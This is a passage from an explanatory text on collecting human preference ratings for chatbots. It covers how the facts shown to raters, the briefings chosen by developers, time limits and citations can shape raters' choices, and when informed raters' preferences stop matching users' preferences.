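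Overall accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when raters could see the assistant's quotations. But raters from earlier rounds could join this later one, so practice may explain part of the increase. This division of labour also fails when the model is confident about a false claim, because the sentence is then never sent to a person.

### Who chooses the information

A developer who decides which facts raters see can influence which answer they choose, even if every fact is true. Raters who read two studies on the benefits of coffee will probably choose differently from raters who read two studies on its risks. A developer can measure this influence by having two experts who disagree each write a briefing, and assigning the briefings to raters at random. If 70% of raters choose answer A after reading one briefing and 50% after reading the other, the choice of briefing caused the difference of 20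 percentage points. Organisers of deliberative polls often have people from opposing sides check the briefing material beforehand.

Extra information also takes time to read. A rater with ten minutes who gets two answers, nine facts about the user and a long critique may go back to judging by length and tone. The added material can also become a surface cue itself. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, and that people might trust them too much.

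Informed raters may also stop sharing the preferences of the people who will use the chatbot. This matters less when the information corrects a mistake, since users presumably want accurate advice about coffee, than when the question is one of taste. Suppose 60% of users prefer the short reply about necklaces, but only 45% of a panel still do after a long discussion of what makes a helpful answer. Training on the panel's final choices would then give most users the reply they like less. A developer that records raters' choices before and after the discussion can use the later choices for questions of fact and the earlier ones for questions of taste.
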